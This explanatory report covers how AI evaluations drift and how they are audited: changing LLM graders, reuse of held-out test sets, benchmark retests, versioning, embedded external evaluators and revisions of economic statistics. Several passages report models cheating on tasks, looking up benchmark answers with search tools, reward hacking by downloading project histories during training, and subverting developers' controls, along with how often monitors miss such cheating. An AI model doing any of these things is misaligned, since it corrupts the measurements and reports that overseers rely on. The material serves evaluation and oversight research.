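A harness that gives models web access is harder to freeze because copies of the answers keep appearing on new sites. Epoch AI points out that testers have to keep updating their list of blocked sites.

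### Frozen tasks with a changing grader

Zhang and Yang tested what happens when a team replaces a language-model grader with a newer version and changes nothing else. They had old and new versions of three open models grade 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, although many people assume that newer graders are harsher. Google's Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test cases, but the difference mostly disappeared on the larger pool.

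The third grader, Mistral-Small, failed in version 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals in the main pool the same score. Of the proposals that made the top 30% under version 3.1, 59% dropped out under version 3.2. The new version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and could still list the defects, so its comments would not have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores, and it graded computer code without trouble.

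Zhang and Yang sort such changes into three kinds, which need different repairs. Suppose the old grader gave three proposals 4, 6 and 8:

| New scores | What changed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 | The starting point of the scale | Subtract 1 from new scores |
| 7, 5, 8 | The order | Re-mark all the old work with the new grader |
| 7, 7, 7 | The ability to tell proposals apart | Don't use the new grader |

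In the second row, if two proposals with the same old score get different new ones, no formula can convert the old scores into the new ones. In the study, the best overall conversion removed less than 8% of the disagreement on individual proposals. This disagreement doesn't show up in an average, and Zhang and Yang suggest testing the new grader with about 200 gradings of a small set of proposals of known quality before it marks anything important.

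A tester can keep an open grader unchanged by saving its weights. A grader on a company's servers may change even if its version name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly a grader's preferences shaped agents that adapt to it. With one dated version of GPT-4o as the grader, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation, but this is a single case and they couldn't inspect the model to confirm it.

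Even a frozen grader can favour one model over another. Suppose two versions of an agent each solve 50 of 100 tasks. The grader accepts every correct solution, but also 5 of the old version's wrong solutions and 15 of the new version's, because the new version writes more convincing ones. The new version then scores 65 and the old one 55, although they solved the same number of tasks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) looked for this effect with three graders and 20 pairs of agent versions on SWE-bench. In 32 of the 60 combinations, the grader's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight cases, the grader's scores alone indicated an upgrade that running the actual tests couldn't establish. The study recommends using such graders for screening and, before any release decision, checking a sample of the outputs being compared.

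Human graders change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Visitors could choose a winner, a tie or "both bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, although Chen and colleagues could only recognise voters by network address, which several people may share.

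The visitors' choices between the two answers were much steadier than their absolute verdicts, which drifted. In 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Fixed reference models can correct for most of the drift in the absolute verdicts. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

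### Why a frozen test wears out

A test can lose value even if its designers never change it. Each time developers see a score, they learn a little about the hidden answers. If they act on what they learn, the next model fits those tasks slightly better than it fits others.

Held-out scores can be inflated without any cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label. The labels were random, so no method could predict them more than half the time. The analyst picked the measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into a predictor, which scored over 63% on the held-out examples. The score was inflated because checking each measurement against the held-out set, though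 it looked like good practice, had turned that set into more training data.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could deliberately overfit the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. Suppose the leaderboard scores submissions on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each label. Each kept submission is right only about 50.6% of the time, but the vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 61% on the leaderboard, but it would still score 50% on new labels.

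### Two ways to ration the feedback

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. For each submission, it compares the scores on the training and held-out sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, which the analyst already had. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering once the budget is used up.

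With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout reports 72% for a model that scores 72% in training and 70% on the held-out set. If the model scores 80% in training and 70% on the held-out set, Thresholdout reports a score near 70%, and the analyst uses up one warning. Analysts who rarely overfit can therefore ask a huge number of questions. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about four points of the true accuracy, with looser settings than the mathematical proof requires.

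The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the best published score by more than a set step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a step of one point:

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.3% | 71% |
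| 4 | 70.5% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.8% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 72% |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown that the second submission did slightly better than the first, and the random-guess attack depends on such hints. With a one-point step, the Ladder's published score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Under attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it increases tenfold between 100 and 10,000 submissions. Over the same range, the Ladder's guaranteed limit on the error rises by at most about a quarter.

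Blum and Hardt also made a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much improvement chance could explain. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a contest on the website Kaggle and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. So the method did little harm to honest competitors, though there was little overfitting in that contest to prevent.

The Ladder assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team with ten accounts would require a test ten times as large. The Ladder would also work badly on small benchmarks. On the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is nearly eight percentage points, and requiring an improvement that large before reporting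 a new score would hide most real improvements.

### The ImageNet retest

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage this had done. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a smaller one, by drawing new images from the original sources and copying the original labelling procedure. Then they ran old and new models on both the original and rebuilt test sets.

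Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a more lenient measure, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its top five guesses, the best model's drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The order of the models hardly changed, however, and the new ImageNet scores followed a simple line:

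new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 60% on the old test would get about 46% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 69%. The better model's lead would grow from 20 points to 22.

Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop. Chance can't explain it, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about a point. Overfitting to the old test should have hurt the later models most, since their developers had had more time to tune them, yet these models lost the least. The remaining explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. The researchers could nearly reproduce the old scores by choosing only the easiest candidates.

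Some of the drop probably came from the scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) evaluated 315 networks on both ImageNet tests. Many of the photographs show several objects, and the gap between the two tests narrowed noticeably when any valid label counted as correct.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested why heavy reuse might do so little harm. If researchers use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old best, they are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule.

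### Retests of language models

The ImageNet result doesn't carry over easily to language models, because they learn from large amounts of web text that can include the test questions and their solutions. Limiting access to scores doesn't keep that material out of the training data.

*VeRA* (2026) comes closest to a retest. It took problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and kept the calculation in each problem but changed the inputs. On the 2024 competition, the accuracy of 16 models fell by 14.2 points on average, and every model did worse. Because the new numbers might have been harder to work with, the study made the same kind of changes to Beyond-AIME, a less widely circulated benchmark of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell 13.2 points more on the AIME than on this control. This is good evidence that familiarity with the problems had inflated the AIME scores,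 and the control makes it stronger than the ImageNet evidence on this point.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) made a smaller change, rewording benchmark questions without altering their meaning. Scores fluctuated, and the study concluded that benchmarks may overestimate what models can do, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Unlike Recht and colleagues, neither study rebuilt a benchmark from its original sources. Still, the rewording study and the ImageNet result together suggest that an old frozen test is more trustworthy for ranking models than for measuring how good any of them is.

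### What freezing costs

Even a test that hasn't leaked stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Under the formula from item response theory, one extra unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but raises a score of 95.3% only to 98.2%. The second gain is about three tasks on a 100-task test.

Raising the pass mark doesn't solve this. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) found that 89% of earlier models scored zero when the mark was high enough to separate the newest ones. A single pass mark can separate only models of similar ability. Partial credit separates a wider range. Maintainers who saved the old attempts could add it without replacing any tasks, but they would be changing the grader.

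Developers usually move to another test instead. The same study examined 57 model cards (the reports companies publish with new models) from seven laboratories. Only about a third of the results on agentic tasks used the same benchmark, version, subset and harness that the laboratory had used for its previous flagship model.

Freezing also preserves mistakes. If Epoch AI had kept FrontierMath exactly as it was, flawed problems would still be lowering every score.

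A frozen test can also keep measuring something that no longer matters much. Yu and colleagues followed one unchanged model while Alibaba's purchasing agent took on new tools and harder requests over four periods. The model's average reward was 0.91 on requests from the first period, but 0.19 on those from the fourth, measured with a version of the reward that left out the skills introduced later. A test using only the original requests would have kept giving 0.91.

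### Secret, refreshed and overlapping tasks

Held-out tasks, such as METR's private ones, protect most directly against leaks because developers can't train on tasks they haven't seen. But secret tasks still become less useful as developers adjust their models in response to the scores, and testers have to send the tasks to whatever server runs the model. Epoch AI notes that developers' own servers often have weaker data-security guarantees than those of other providers. Testers who use other providers for that reason may run into the faults that Epoch AI found there, such as answers that break off early.

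Another option is to replace the tasks regularly. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, plans to publish numbered waves of 300 tasks. Each wave stays fixed, and testers report the wave along with the score, so scores within a wave can be compared. Scores from different waves can't be compared directly, because the designers intend to make each wave harder than the last. If one model scores 60% on the first wave and a newer one scores 55% on the second, either could be the better model.

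If a benchmark keeps a fixed core of tasks in every version, scores on that core show whether models have improved, and the other tasks can change to match what people want from models. *ClawProBench* (2026) freezes 68 tasks and lets the others change, with labels that record how exposed each has been. The core has to be fairly large to be useful. With 68 tasks, the standard error for a model that passes half of them is about six percentage points, which is too large to detect small gains reliably.

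*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the core, a set of anchor questions, as a measuring scale. It runs a panel of models on the anchors to estimate how difficult each question is. When a model is too strong or too weak for the anchors, the method generates new questions near the model's limit and places them on the same scale. Results from old and new questions are then comparable as long as the anchors don't leak. Every scale built on item response theory is vulnerable to such leaks.

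A secret core of tasks alongside public tasks that change seems the best of these arrangements for tracking progress over several years. It also takes the most work, because someone has to keep writing new tasks, prevent the core from leaking and rerun old models while they are still available.

### A fixed reward chosen at the end

Yu and colleagues trained their purchasing agent on a changing reward but scored every model with the same fixed reward, the final version. Before training, they set aside 100 requests from each period and did not use them to train the agent or design the reward.

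The researchers compared their system, G-CAST, with AutoTrainess, an automated training system that doesn't revise its objective in this way. Each score is an average over all periods up to that point.

| Period | What G-CAST's training reward covered | G-CAST | AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format and rules of interaction | 0.9240 | 0.9360 |
| 2 | Also unsupported facts and answers that only report a failed search | 0.8835 | 0.8935 |
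| 3 | Also choosing and following written procedures, called skills | 0.9288 | 0.9210 |
| 4 | The same formula, applied to files and longer tasks | 0.8078 | 0.7911 |

G-CAST trailed in the first two periods and led in the last two. It took the lead in Period 3, when its training reward became identical to the evaluation reward. Some of the lead may therefore come from training directly on the measure that Yu and colleagues used to judge it.

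A separate experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues continued training from the same starting model with either the unchanged or the revised reward. The revised reward raised the score on Period 3 requests by 0.074, as expected from a reward that covers skills. But it also raised the score on Period 2 requests by 0.061, even though the skill terms apply only to requests that need a skill.

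Yu and colleagues had a good reason not to use an early version as the standard. When they checked attempts that had earned high rewards, they found two common kinds of failure, with false-positive rates of 84% and 82%. In both, the agent ran a plausible search and then gave prices, links or phone numbers that weren't in the results. An evaluation frozen at the first version would have counted many of these failures as successes.

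Using the last version of a reward also has a drawback. Researchers who fix a reward before the experiment commit to a measure without knowing how their system will score on it. Yu and colleagues wrote their last version in response to failures they found in their own system, so it concentrates on the things they worked to improve. Nothing suggests that they chose it to make G-CAST look good, but a reader can't rule out an unintentional bias in its favor.

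The final version also can't show whether the revisions were improvements, because it treats the last revision as correct. If the Period 3 terms contain an error, both the training and the evaluation rewarded it. The final reward also penalises unsupported facts, which G-CAST's training didn't do in Period 1, so it judges the Period 1 model partly on something it wasn't trained for.

One remedy is to score every saved model with every version of the reward. If the Period 3 model scores higher than the Period 2 model under both the old and the new version, the progress doesn't depend on which version is used. If it scores higher only under the new one, the gain comes from what the revision added, and a human check of those answers would show whether customers are better off.

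Designers can also test a measure on something that didn't exist when they chose it. Zhang and Yang disclosed that they settled the thresholds for their grader check after some of their data had come in. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to two later pairs of graders, and the diagnoses fit. Yu and colleagues could likewise keep their final reward fixed for a fifth period, although new tools might then bring requests that it can't evaluate.

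## What can audits and revision records catch?

Freezing an evaluation preserves its faults, so someone still has to look for them. An auditor can inspect a benchmark's tasks, transcripts of a model's runs, a training reward before the developer uses it, or a developer's published claims.

| What the auditor examines | Who usually does it | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark's tasks and grader | Maintainers and outside researchers | Questions, answer key or tests | Answers that models copy from elsewhere |
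| Transcripts of a model's runs | Evaluators, often with a second model as screener | A full record of every attempt | Cheating that looks like honest work |
| A training reward, before use | The developer | Grader, training tasks, sample attempts | Exploits that the model finds later in training |
| A developer's published claims | Reviewers whom the developer invites | The unredacted report and its evidence | Risks that the developer didn't look for |

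### Auditing the tasks

A task audit can start before anyone runs a model. The auditor looks for correct solutions that the grader rejects and wrong solutions that it accepts. When Rajan tried to write incorrect repairs that would pass, he succeeded on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. That is a minimum, because someone else might have succeeded on some of the other 35. The sample is also small, so even if the 49 tasks were chosen at random, his success rate across the whole benchmark might be anywhere from about 16% to 41%.

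A first audit may also miss faults. Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed more FrontierMath problems than its AI-assisted review had flagged, though some of the extra changes may have been minor.

The transcripts in Cursor's audit showed how often Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix, which inspecting the questions and tests would not have revealed.

### Reading the transcripts

Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions, according to NIST. Blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Transcripts can reveal such copying, but measuring how much it raised scores usually requires a second run with the source blocked.

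Long runs produce more text than people can read, so evaluators often have a model screen the transcripts. In Zhong and colleagues' study, these models missed from a third to more than half of the cheating on larger software tasks.

False alarms matter too, especially when cheating is rare. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the screener catches half of the cheats but wrongly flags 3% of the honest attempts. It flags 39 attempts, and only 10 of them are cheats. An evaluator who published the raw count would report a cheating rate of 3.9%, almost twice the true rate of 2%. If people read the 39 flagged transcripts and discard the false alarms, the reported rate drops to 1%, half the true rate. Evaluators can estimate both kinds of error by giving the screener transcripts they already know to be honest or dishonest, and by reading a random sample of the transcripts it passed.

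### Can one model audit another?

An auditing model may share the blind spots of the model it audits, particularly if both come from the same developer or learned from the same text. Fan and Yoon's test of rubric judges gives some support to this worry, since the much newer of their two OpenAI judges awarded points for deleted content only somewhat less often than the older one.

Models have also found errors that people missed. Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and the benchmark had been in use for well over a year before the AI-assisted review flagged many of them. Epoch AI had people check the flagged problems, which protects against false alarms but not against errors the reviewing model overlooked.

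Using an auditor from another developer removes one source of shared errors. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude-based agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. The results left Anthropic somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model it tested except o3. One company's model can therefore find problems in another's, but the exercise didn't measure how many problems Claude missed. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same web text, so they may still share some errors.

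A second auditor adds little if it tends to miss the same cheats as the first. If two auditors each miss 20% of the cheats and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. If the second instead misses 80% of the cheats that the first one misses, together they miss 16%. Evaluators can measure this overlap by planting known cheats and checking whether both auditors miss the same ones. Without such a test, agreement between two models is weak evidence that a transcript is honest.

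### Checking a reward before training

A reward auditor can damage good answers on purpose and check whether the grader detects the damage, as Fan and Yoon did. An auditor can also read the answers that earned high rewards, as Yu and colleagues did with their purchasing agent.

Both methods use answers from the current model. If that model tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who reads 300 attempts has about a 3% chance of seeing it. Over 100,000 training attempts, the exploit will appear about ten times, and the reward will reinforce it each time. The Qwen team's coding model started downloading project histories only in the later stages of training, after the team had cleaned the tasks. An audit before training would probably have passed that reward, so developers need to repeat the audit on checkpoints throughout training.

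### Reviewing what developers claim

Outsiders have more experience checking published claims. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with the company's assessment of the risk. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

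A reviewer with this access can spot a weak argument or an unjustified redaction, but the developer chose the evidence and wrote the argument. The reviewer may never learn about a test the developer didn't run. A review of a risk report also doesn't cover the benchmark scores in a launch announcement, such as those OpenAI changed for GPT-6 Astra.

Audits can also come too late. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four claims that a developer should be able to support and that evaluators inside the company should check: that training didn't reward subversion (attempts by a model to undermine its developers' controls),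 that strong tests don't bring it out, that it never happened during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Evaluators can't check the claim about training from a report alone, because the evidence is in the training tasks, the rewards and the model's attempts.

### Version numbers for evaluations

An audit may lead maintainers to revise a measure, and readers then need to know which version produced each score. Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for AISI's Inspect harness, gives each task a version such as 3-A. Under the rules in its *Task Versioning*, maintainers raise the number when a change could make results incomparable. Such changes include a new scoring rule, different data, a reworded prompt or a bug fix that affects results. They advance the letter when a change could break other people's software, as when they rename a setting.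 Neither part goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but not 2-A.

An example in Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows why the number matters. It uses MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and its scores are illustrative. GPT-4o scores 90.9%. The evaluator then upgrades the software and runs GPT-5, which scores 95.5%. The obvious conclusion is that GPT-5 is 4.6 points better, but the upgrade also moved the task from version 3-A to 4-B, which gave models a longer time limit. Running each model on the other version as well fills in the comparison:

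| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

GPT-5 leads by 3.1 points on version 3 and 3.5 on version 4. The remaining 1.1 to 1.5 points of the original gap came from the change of version. Either lead could easily be luck, since the standard error of the original gap is about 7.5 points. The two original scores match 20 and 21 successes out of 22, so the models differ by one competition.

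An evaluator can make the comparison fair by running the old model, if it is still available, on the new version of the evaluation, or by running the new model on the old version. Either option means paying for more runs.

The versioning scheme depends on maintainers noticing that a change could affect scores. The version number doesn't show how large the effect is, and it doesn't reflect changes outside the collection, such as an unannounced update to a grader on a company's servers. It can also change for tasks that are themselves unchanged, because a change to one task updates the version of every task in the same evaluation.

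Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* also requires maintainers to add a changelog entry whenever an evaluation's version changes. Each entry names the evaluation and describes the change, but sometimes omits the reason, which a reader would also want when judging whether a revision favoured somebody's model. The MLE-bench entry for version 3-A says that maintainers dropped a competition because it was no longer available, but the entry for 4-B lists a longer time limit without giving a reason.

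### Keeping the old score

In February 2025 Hugging Face found that the grader on its Open LLM Leaderboard had rejected correct mathematical answers because of their formatting, and it rescored 3,751 submissions. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, an article from the AI Research Center, the average score on the affected test rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The article recommends recording which version of the grader produced each result and keeping the revision visible after maintainers recompute old scores. Otherwise a reader who remembers the old ranking can't tell whether the models, the questions or the grader changed.

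A shared database called EveryEvalEver applies a similar rule to results from many sources. As IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains, every record gets its own identifier, and contributors can't delete or quietly overwrite it. If two testers report different scores for the same model and benchmark, both scores stay in the database, along with what is known about how each tester ran the model. Scores from two nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, and Hugging Face once traced conflicting scores for a Llama model to different evaluation harnesses.

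Keeping both scores helps only if the records contain enough detail to explain the difference, and they often don't. Developers identified the platform that ran their model in 2% of cases and disclosed important settings such as temperature less than a quarter of the time. EveryEvalEver accepts incomplete records but can mark the missing fields, so a reader can at least see that a comparison is unsafe. The researchers reran tests from one established leaderboard, got results that mostly agreed with the official ones, and traced the disagreements to faults in the procedure.

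### Reward Reports

A benchmark's changelog doesn't record why a model was trained to behave in a certain way. Developers would need a similar record of the reward for that, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed one. In a Reward Report, designers write down what a system is optimising for, why they chose that objective, what they expect it to do and what evidence would show that they were wrong. They update the report as the system and its use change.

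Model cards usually describe a finished model. Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new card for each version isn't enough, because cards don't record the designers' assumptions and a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

Such a report might have helped with OpenAI's goblin problem. In an entry for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI could have recorded that the reward was meant to encourage playful language in general, and that a single topic winning most comparisons would be a sign of failure. Someone would then have had a reason to run the comparison that OpenAI made only after goblins had spread through several models. With a dated record of the reward, a developer can also see which checkpoints came before a mistake.

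Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for systems including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. They did so as outside researchers, and it is unclear whether any leading developer has adopted the format. Some developers have produced narrower equivalents. Yu and colleagues published what each version of their purchasing agent's reward covered and why they changed it. OpenAI's goblin post explains one faulty reward in detail, but only after the fact. OpenAI also keeps records of its interventions in training and has agreed to show them to Apollo.

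### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes?

Outside auditors depend on the companies they audit for access, and sometimes for money. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access" at his company too. Both have since started, on different terms:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Limits on publishing |
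|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
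| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Redactions, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

METR has the widest access of the four. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

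Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits this condition poorly. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is big enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy as a client. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms with other significant business at an AI company shouldn't act as its embedded evaluators.

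Non-profit evaluators are less exposed to this problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment and workspace. But under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Companies also choose their evaluators, so one with unwelcome findings might not be invited back, whoever pays its salaries.

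Publication rights have already helped readers judge how far to trust an audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on METR's word, even though they can't check the conclusions.

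OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

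Staff may also be afraid to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that account. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has noticed a faulty reward may now hesitate to tell an auditor.

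### Do these auditors see training rewards?

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says it committed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could meet that commitment without showing anyone its training rewards.

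OpenAI's pilots go further than this wording requires. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, Apollo will receive code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any reasoning the model wrote, and will be able to question intermediate checkpoints. Apollo plans a separate public report on training incentives. METR will use checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A fourth assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will study models' internal activity to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent audit, since Goodfire reports mainly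 to OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo is asking only whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, so a reward that encouraged goblins, or one that scored slightly wrong answers too highly, could pass its audit. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations detect reward hacking, but not the rewards themselves. METR can set its own priorities within the run it studies and might find a wider range of faults.

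None of these audits takes place before training, so any faulty reward that Apollo or METR finds will already have changed the model.

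## How do statistical offices revise their figures?

National statistical offices also revise figures after publishing them, and announce most revisions in advance. Both their routines for this and the ways governments have got round them are decades old.

Early figures are provisional because users want them before all the data have arrived. For a first estimate, the office uses the survey replies received so far and fills the gaps with trends and assumptions. It replaces these stand-ins as late replies, tax records and larger annual surveys arrive. It also recalculates the seasonal adjustment, which removes regular patterns such as Christmas hiring, and every few years it changes its method.

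Falling response rates leave statistical offices with more missing data to fill in. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), an International Monetary Fund article, reports that the response rate to the UK's Labour Force Survey dropped below 15% in 2023. Britain temporarily suspended some releases that depended on the survey.

### One quarter of US growth

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, three times in about three months. It then revises the figure again in annual updates. For the first quarter of 2014 it published these growth rates:

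| Estimate | Date | Growth, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 30 April 2014 | +0.1% |
| Second | 29 May 2014 | −1.0% |
| Third | 25 June 2014 | −2.9% |
| Annual revision | 30 July 2014 | −2.1% |
| Next annual revision | 30 July 2015 | −0.9% |

Much of the drop between May and June came from health care. Millions of Americans had just gained insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and the BEA had assumed that spending on care rose strongly. A Census Bureau survey of service companies then showed that this spending had fallen.

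These revisions were unusually large, but expressing them as annual rates makes them look larger. An annual rate of −2.9% means output shrank by about 0.7% during the quarter, and the advance and third estimates differed by about 0.75% of output.

### One month of US jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs through a monthly survey of employers and publishes three estimates for each month. Its estimate of new jobs in March 2024 was 303,000 when published in April, 315,000 in May and 310,000 in June.

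In its annual benchmark revision, the BLS compares the survey's job total for March with a nearly complete count, taken mostly from the unemployment-insurance records that employers must file. In August 2024 the BLS announced that the total for March 2024 was probably 818,000 too high. The final correction, in February 2025, was 598,000, or 0.4% of all jobs. Spread over the preceding year, it lowered each month's job growth by about 50,000.

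The three monthly estimates had stayed within 12,000 of one another, but their agreement was weak evidence of accuracy because all three relied on the same survey. The sample misses new companies at first, so the BLS models their hiring, and any error in the model affects all three estimates.

### News or noise?

A statistical office may revise a figure because it has learned something new or because the first figure contained an error. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) turned this distinction into two hypotheses.

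News: *f* = *p* + *v*, where *v* is uncorrelated with *p*

Noise: *p* = *f* + *e*, where *e* is uncorrelated with *f*

Under the news hypothesis, the first figure is the best possible forecast of the final one, so nothing known when it was published could have predicted the revision *v*. Under the noise hypothesis, the first figure is the final one plus a measurement error *e*.

Each hypothesis has its own test. To test for news, a researcher fits the line

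*f* − *p* = *a* + *b* × *p* + error

to many past quarters and checks whether *a* and *b* are both zero. If they aren't, users could have predicted the revisions from the first figures. A stricter version adds other things that people knew at the time, such as interest rates and share prices. To test for noise, the researcher fits

*p* − *f* = *a* + *b* × *f* + error

and again checks whether *a* and *b* are zero.

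The news and noise hypotheses also predict different spreads. If the first figures have a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of 4 and the revisions add news with a variance of 1, the final figures have a variance of 5. Under the noise hypothesis, the first figures vary more than the final ones. If the final figures have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the first figures have a variance of 5, and the best guess for a final figure keeps only four-fifths of the first figure's departure from the average. For example, if growth averages 2% and the first estimate is 4%, the best guess for the final figure is 3.6%.

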